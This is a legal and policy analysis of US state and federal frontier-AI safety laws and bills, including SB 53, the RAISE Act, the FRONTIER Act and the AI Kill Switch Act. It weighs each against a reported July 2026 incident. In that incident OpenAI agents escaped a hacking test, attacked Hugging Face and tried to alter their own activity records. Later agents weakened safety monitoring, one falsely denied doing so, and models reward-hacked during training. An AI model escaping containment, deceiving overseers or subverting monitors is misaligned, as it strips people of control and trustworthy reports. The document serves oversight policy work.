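The signatories read the document differently. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text is consistent with Amodei's view, because it acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

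### What California and New York require

Developers cannot opt out of state law. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
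|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
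| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of several things, such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

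SB 53 also covers internal use, which most of the federal arrangements neglect. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is probably the closest thing in American law to a routine report on the stage at which the July breach happened. Its weakness is that the company writes both the assessment and the summary.

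#### Whether California's law covered the July breach

SB 53's duty to report incidents is much narrower than its coverage of internal use might suggest. The law lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident but does not define loss of control. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so that category does not apply. The harm was also far below the $1 billion threshold.

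One remaining category might apply, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had tried hard to alter the records of their own actions, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such behavior, but this probably does not help OpenAI because ExploitGym tests hacking. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

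Even if the breach counted, the reporting deadline would have added little. OpenAI's staff found evidence against their own agents on July 20, so a California report would have been due by August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. If New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have been July 23. Neither law clearly requires a report of a near miss like the one in May unless it involves deception or serious harm.

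The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed might have done better. It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Hochul's amendments spared companies from following two sets of rules by bringing New York into line with California, but also removed the broader definition of a safety incident and the only provision in either law that could have blocked a model's deployment.

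The two October cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring fit California's deception category better, at least the one in which the agent then falsely denied it. But the public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, partly to protect trade secrets and security. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents once a year.

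#### Enforcement so far

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the office does not appear to have sought any by early December 2026. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face one, so the law relies heavily on companies' concern for their reputations. Employees who report a catastrophic danger have separate protection and can sue an employer that retaliates.

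In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had said its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached the "high" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. The group argued that at this level the framework called for extra safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently over long periods.

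The dispute concerned the central mechanism of SB 53, which holds developers to their own written commitments rather than telling them which safeguards to use. As with deception law, vague promises are therefore harder to enforce. Legislators chose this approach because there were no agreed standards to put in the statute. It does at least let the state punish a company that publishes a clear rule and ignores it.

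Some states may go further. Illinois' SB 315 calls for annual outside audits, with penalties of $3 million, according to Airia, a company that sells AI governance software. Required audits would fill a gap in California's law, which requires developers to explain how they use outside evaluators but not to give any particular evaluator access.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

The Trump administration has been trying to get rid of some state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, after Congress declined to stop states from regulating AI, the president signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the order's instructions to federal agencies. The Justice Department was to create a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department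 was to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, and deny states with such laws some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain how its statute might override state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

Frontier safety laws were not the order's main target. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* reports that a draft mentioned both California's and Colorado's laws, but the final version named only Colorado's, which concerned discrimination by AI systems. Still, the text published by the White House requires the Commerce Department to look for laws that force AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. SB 53 consists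 mostly of disclosure duties, so the department could identify it as one of these laws. The order also calls for draft legislation to override state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety, but it does not list catastrophic risk as an exception.

The order cannot displace any state law by itself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, to federal statutes and treaties, and to regulations that a statute authorizes, but not to a president's instructions to his own officials. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Justice Department therefore has to base each lawsuit on a statute or a provision of the Constitution, just as it would without the order. The center, a liberal legal institute, also argues that the president can't change the terms Congress set for the broadband money.

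The agencies' routes are not much easier. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communication by wire and radio, and would have to persuade a court that this authority covers AI developers' safety records. A policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only sets out how the agency interprets its statute, and since *Loper Bright* judges need not accept that interpretation. The FTC would also have trouble arguing that a duty to report an escaped model requires anyone to alter a truthful output.

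The federal government has two more plausible constitutional arguments against SB 53. One is that California is regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. The other argument is that California is forcing companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and other contested content. A report that a model tampered with its own monitoring is much closer to ordinary safety reporting, which courts usually allow. But a company could argue that making it publish a framework forces it to give opinions about disputed risks.

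As far as is publicly known, the task force had not tested either argument against SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. It did go to court over Colorado's law, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued to block the law in April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex while exempting efforts to increase diversity. In May, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one.

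Federal pressure can therefore change a state's law without a final judgment, although Colorado's legislators and businesses had been unhappy with the original law for two years. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not regulate how AI systems treat different groups. Only Congress could remove the duties California and New York impose without first winning in court, and several federal bills would do so.

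## Bills that would require reporting, testing and outside audits

Several members of Congress want to impose federal duties on AI developers, either to replace the state laws or to add to them. Neither chamber had passed any of their bills by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved one modest measure in June. The bill, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish CAISI permanently in law. With secure funding, the center could hire more testers, but developers could still refuse testing.

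### From a June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, two days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Much of the draft follows California's SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold, the published risk framework that covers internal use, and the deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, though the reports would go to CAISI. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes CAISI-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations. They would check whether a developer followed its framework and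 whether the framework was good enough. CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale.

The draft would protect employees who report violations of federal AI law. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the employee and pay twice the lost wages. But an OpenAI employee worried in May about agents reaching the internet would have had this protection only if the agents' behavior, or the company's response to it, broke a federal rule.

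In June LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted the draft to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

The sponsors' next version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), moved in that direction. They introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and said they had developed it as part of the earlier framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the same six members). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

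- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model when it releases the model.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a risk framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
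- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verification organization, which reports on it at least every six months.

The lower revenue figure and the spending test would cover a company that spends billions on training before it sells much. The June draft would have missed such a company. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, as saying "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The tiers are a reasonable answer to David Sacks's complaint that audits cost a small company as much as a large one.

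A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules after public notice and comment. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending to keep them from eventually covering ordinary startups. The under secretary could not lower them, however, even though a dangerous model might someday need less computing power than the threshold, as DeepSeek's cheap training run illustrated.

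A company that broke the reporting or audit rules would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. The Justice Department could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. The July text has no whistleblower section. The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

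### Testing by the Energy Department

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of adverse incidents. Those incidents include loss of control, according to Roll Call. The department oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has secure computers and scientists with security clearances.

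Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the program and give the department whatever information it asked for, which could include the model weights. A developer that didn't comply could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day it was in violation. The bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet in testing. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

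| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No set deadline; the department asks for information |
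| Who checks the developer | Licensed private auditors | Private auditors, plus licensed assessors for the largest | Energy Department |
| Who is in charge | CAISI | New under secretary of commerce | Energy Department |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | At least $1 million a day |
| Internal use | Framework must cover it | Framework, regular summaries and assessments must cover it | Department could ask about it, but the ban applies to release |
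| State law | Overrides laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Leaves it alone |
| Status | Discussion draft | In House committees since July 23, 2026 | In the Senate, without a floor vote |

### The Hugging Face breach under each bill

The June draft would have told the government nothing new, because it has the same 15-day deadline as California's law.

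The FRONTIER Act might have worked much better. Unlike California's law, it lists "loss of control of such model" as a reportable incident with no condition attached. Its 72-hour reporting deadline also runs from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company that had the facts but didn't draw the obvious conclusion could still be late.

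OpenAI had some of those facts in May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to tell the government within three days, well over a month before the attack. If only the June 27 alert counted, the deadline would have been June 30, eight days before the attack began. A company that did not report until July 21 would have been 21 days late and could have owed up to $21 million. But if neither event counted, the report could have come after the public knew, as it could under New York's law.

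The result depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. Under the broad definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, an agent that goes online against its instructions clearly qualifies. OpenAI could argue that nobody had lost control, because its staff could have stopped the test at any time. The under secretary might settle this by regulation, but Congress could settle it more reliably by stating in the statute that any escape from a test environment counts, whether or not it hurts anyone.

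The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public report incidents to the under secretary. An official who had a report from Hugging Face and an earlier one from OpenAI about agents getting out of a test might have connected the two before OpenAI did. The under secretary would have to read every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public, though ignoring them would be a poor choice in a case like this one.

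A separate House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), also addresses incident reporting. A law on reporting alone could avoid most of the disputes over tests and auditors.

None of the three texts in the table would clearly have required anyone outside OpenAI to test the prototype before the company used it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could have asked for the prototype if officials had known it existed. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to have a written process for deciding whether to use a model internally, and an assessor with access to its staff and systems. A good assessor would probably have asked how the company kept the agents off the internet.

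More testing also brings a danger, because OpenAI's agents escaped during the kind of evaluation these bills encourage. The FRONTIER Act's list of what a framework must cover includes protecting model weights from unauthorized transfer but does not mention keeping a model contained during a test. The under secretary could add that to the minimum requirements, and the July incident is a strong reason to do so.

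### Whether anyone can measure loss of control

The most detailed objection to this kind of law comes from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates a proposal that OpenAI published in June, not a bill. But most of the criticism also applies to the bills, because OpenAI's plan has similar parts, including published frameworks, annual audits and federal evaluation of models.

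Khan points out that no accepted way exists to measure loss of control, or AI systems' progress at improving themselves, although both are central to OpenAI's plan. It is also unclear which events a company would have to report. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

Misuse is easier to test for than loss of control. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), Anthropic got its models back online in June by adding a filter that blocked the disputed jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI judged the protection "extraordinarily strong". The testers knew the technique and could count how often it worked. To predict whether a model will someday leave its test environment on its own, they would have to anticipate something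 nobody asked it to do.

The FRONTIER Act requires even more of its licensed assessors, who must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

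This objection has much more force against pass-or-fail judgments than against incident reports. An engineer can see that an agent has reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment without a theory of AI motives. After an incident, outside investigators can also establish what happened, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI's transcripts.

The sponsors would address this by letting the rules change as the science does. The under secretary would review the requirements for frameworks every year. Assessors would have to explain how their methods would keep up with the technology, and would lose their licenses if those methods became obsolete. These provisions are sensible, but they don't supply a valid test in the first year. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has an advantage here, because a government program with access to the models could develop better tests before Congress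 made anything depend on passing them.

### Whether there would be enough auditors

Khan also doubts that the private assessors exist yet, and OpenAI's plan would need a new industry of them. Khan thinks government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. The Energy Department program would use government testers.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill allows for a shortage of licensed assessors. The largest developers would not need one until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first assessor able to take the work. The delay is realistic, but it has no limit. If nobody qualified for a license, the requirement would never take effect, and the largest developers would have only the ordinary annual audit of whether a company follows its own framework. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report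 every year on how many licensed assessors there were and how independent they were of the AI industry.

The developer would also choose and pay its assessor, a familiar weakness of private auditing. The bill tries to offset this by having the assessor send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had approved proved too risky, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Developers could black out parts of the published reports, but officials could see the originals.

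The bill, however, protects licensed assessors from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe unless the assessor's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few firms might enter the business, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But it also means the bill would rely almost entirely on the threat of losing a license to keep assessors careful.

In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would decide what subjects a framework must cover and set minimum requirements, but the developer would still identify the risk thresholds it uses to judge its own models. Trahan said in September that her bill should "just be the start". She also defended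 giving the work to the Commerce Department rather than the national security agencies, saying Commerce would do it "out in the open where the public can see it".

### What would happen to state laws

The two House texts share a history, but their preemption clauses differ. The June draft would override any state or local law specifically aimed at the development of AI models for three years. It would still let states regulate how people use AI, and would preserve general laws and ordinary lawsuits.

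The American Civil Liberties Union objected that a model's harmful behavior often comes from its training, so a state that could regulate only the model's later use might act too late. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* reports that objection and the sponsors' reply that "risks from AI don't stop at state lines" and that companies shouldn't have "to navigate dozens of legal regimes".

The July text is narrower but permanent. It would bar states from enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reports. This addresses much of the ACLU's objection, because a state could still act against a discriminatory model. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, since it falls outside those areas.

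The word "new" leaves some doubt, because California could argue that SB 53, which is already in force, imposes nothing new. But *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is aimed at, so a court might well decide that the sponsors meant to include them.

Khan's worry about OpenAI's plan, that Congress would switch off state laws before the federal system worked, applies directly to the July text. Its preemption clause has no delayed start. If it had become law on January 1, 2027, events would have gone roughly like this:

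1. On January 1, 2027, states lose the power to enforce their own rules in the three areas. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect that day, is mostly unenforceable from the beginning.
2. By June 30, 2027, the under secretary must open a channel for incident reports and issue rules on frameworks and assessors.
3. On January 1, 2028, large developers must have their frameworks in place and hire auditors.
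4. If the first assessor gets its license that same day, the largest developers must hire one by January 1, 2029.

A developer might have no duty in effect to report an escaped model to anyone for up to six months, and it would not need a published framework for a year. The gap could last longer, because agencies miss deadlines. Spencer Fane notes that the August 1 deadline in Trump's June order passed without a public framework. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in effect until the matching federal duty begins.

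The sponsors' concern about conflicting state rules is fair, but it applies less to frontier safety than to AI law in general. New York changed its law to match California's, and OpenAI, in its proposal, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as an emerging consensus. Filing two or three similar reports would probably be affordable for a company that can spend $1 billion on AI.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, but they had not released it by mid-September. Aides told Roll Call that it builds on a bill the committee approved in the previous Congress. That bill put its heaviest duties on AI used for purposes such as running critical infrastructure, and let companies certify their own compliance. A new law built the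 same way would not have covered the July breach, because OpenAI's prototype was not in use for any of those purposes.

A Senate draft that Reuters described in September was more ambitious. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Depending on its wording, a duty of care could cover carelessness during internal tests. The draft would also override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the Thune talks and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

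By November, leading House proposals had moved to that position. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, backed by civil penalties. Maloy said it would also bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the developers' work. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

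Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act as well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that her new version, the SAFE AI Act and a licensing bill from Senator Adam Schiff would all leave stronger state laws in place, which it calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It describes Trahan's bill as the least prescriptive of the three.

If states can go further than federal law, a federal delay does less harm, because California's reporting requirement stays in force while the Commerce Department writes its rules. But developers would not get the single set of rules they wanted, and a state could still pass a law that conflicts with the others. The SAFE AI sponsors had a discussion draft by early December. Beyer had said when they released the outline that they were still taking advice on the text, so they still have time to decide whether developers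 must report a near miss like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May.

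## Bills that would let the government block or shut down a model

An auditor who finds that a model is dangerous may still have no power to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a developer to slow a model down or turn it off. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

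The Act would also require developers to build the kill switch. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no current law guarantees that the leading developers "can actually shut a system down" when it escapes human control.

### What the Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. A company would have duties under the Act if it operates such a system, offers it to others as a hosted service or through a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would update these definitions every year.

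Within 90 days of enactment, DHS would have to issue rules requiring each of these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down entirely. DHS would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup system or an older version.

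Four kinds of incident could lead to an order, provided they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

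The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission, but the examples don't limit the definition. A chatbot that flatters customers to keep them talking might also be pursuing a goal nobody intended. Only the second kind of incident requires a minimum amount of harm.

An order would work like this:

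1. The homeland security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and the records of its activity, and tells users how the order may affect them.
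4. DHS checks that the company has complied, by inspecting its premises if necessary, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
6. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

A company could be penalized up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At $20 million a day, it would owe $500 million after 25 days, which equals the smallest revenue that brings a company under the Act. DHS would have to hold a hearing before imposing either penalty.

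The Act sets no standard of proof. The secretary only has to "determine" that an incident has occurred, and a court would probably ask whether that decision was reasonable and supported by evidence, not whether it was correct. But the incident must already have happened, so a secretary who merely expected a model to escape could not issue an order.

The duty to preserve evidence would be valuable after a breach like the one in July, because OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records. It would also require the company to keep a copy of the dangerous model, which someone could steal, so an order would need to specify how to store it.

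### The July breach under the Act

The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason to pass the bill, but the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13. That was the day the intrusion ended and a week before OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible. The drafters therefore could not have written that version with the breach in mind, and it is poorly suited to dealing with one like it.

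The table assumes at first that the Act applied. The public record gives days for most of these events, not hours.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the Act could have done |
|---|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission | If this counted as an incident, OpenAI must report it within 15 days, so by June 15 at the latest |
| June 27 | Staff decide that a security alert does not require stopping the test | If only this counted, the report is due on July 12 |
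| July 8 | The main attack begins | Without an earlier report, DHS doesn't know and can't act |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents are inside Hugging Face's servers | A report due on July 12 arrives partway through |
| July 16 | Hugging Face says publicly that an unknown agent system attacked it | DHS can subpoena developers, but doesn't know which one to give an order |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud | An order could still stop something if DHS has found the source |
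| July 20 | OpenAI's staff find evidence against their own agents | A report is due by August 4 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | DHS can issue an order immediately |

If DHS had issued an order at noon on July 21, OpenAI would have had until noon on July 23 to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary would have had to answer by noon on July 28 at the latest. The intrusion at Hugging Face had ended eight days before the order. The subpoena power might have been more useful than the power to order a shutdown. On July 16, officials could have asked every covered developer to search its logs for Hugging Face's name, and OpenAI might have found its agents before they got into OpenAI's own cloud on July 19.

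OpenAI could argue, however, that none of this applied because its agents were taking a test, a problem Broadband Breakfast points out. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's production servers were not one. But the bill's exclusion for red-teaming also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and ExploitGym was a structured test. A court could reasonably side with either party.

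The prototype raises a separate problem because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone. Broadband Breakfast reads the Act as covering only systems that a company offers to others. The text can also be read more broadly, since it defines a covered system by its cost alone. If OpenAI's commercial models made it a covered company, it would have to be able to shut down every system that meets the cost threshold, including an unreleased one. But the revenue test is based on what the company earned from "such technology" in the previous year. If each model counts separately, even GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026, would not have been covered until January 2027.

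Congress could fix both problems in a few lines by limiting the testing exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment and applying the revenue test to the whole company. Even without those changes, the Act would work better on the two cases of weakened safety monitoring that OpenAI disclosed in October, because it lists subverting a monitoring mechanism as an example of loss of control.

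### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed that the draft was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

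Under the draft bill described in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), independent evaluators would assess the largest developers every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

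Winning that order would be hard. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which could end suits like the one Public Citizen filed in November.

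The draft is narrower than what Anthropic requested in June. The company's policy framework called for a power to block or deter models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A model could pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm within a year without posing an imminent one. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Politico says would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. But Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

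Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended going to court first. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but agreed that "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. Cimino also said Anthropic would revise the language on state laws and was open to changing the harm thresholds.

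### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei's own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published six weeks after the leak, goes further than his company's draft. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back, by choice or by law, when they see signs of trouble. He wants the government to be able to block risky training as well as releases. He also wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

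The wait would have more effect as AI research got faster. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each model with help from the previous one. A 90-day wait would stretch that to at most 210 days, less than double. If AI later cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait could stretch it to 120 days, four times as long. Anthropic's 14-day wait would stretch it to at most 44 days. The actual times could be shorter, because the developer could keep working with older models during the wait.

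The extra time would help only if someone used it to examine the new model. It also would not have prevented the July breach, which happened during a hacking test, not AI research. A developer would probably run that kind of test while it waited. The power to block training is more relevant, because some of OpenAI's models had earned rewards during a training run after exploiting their surroundings. But an official would have had to find out about those rewards and recognize them as a warning.

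### Sanders's pause and ban

Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was planning a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A pause has a large advantage over the other designs because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a dangerous model in time. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks and didn't stop the test, and officials would have known less than the staff did.

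A ban on superintelligence is hard to define because it has to identify superintelligence before anyone builds it, and no accepted test can do that. Congress could instead limit training computation, but that would forbid some large, harmless models and allow a small, efficient one that was dangerous. A pause would also have to cover more than training. OpenAI had already trained its prototype when the prototype attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that stopped only new training runs would have let the test go ahead. A pause would also prevent the benefits of safe models along with the dangers of unsafe ones, even if China agreed to pause as well.

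| Design | When the government could act | Who decides | When a judge gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Homeland security secretary | After the order |
| Anthropic's draft | When disaster is imminent | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Before the order |
| Amodei's November plan | During training or before release; the wait is automatic | Government officials for blocking; the statute for the wait | Depends on the legislative text |
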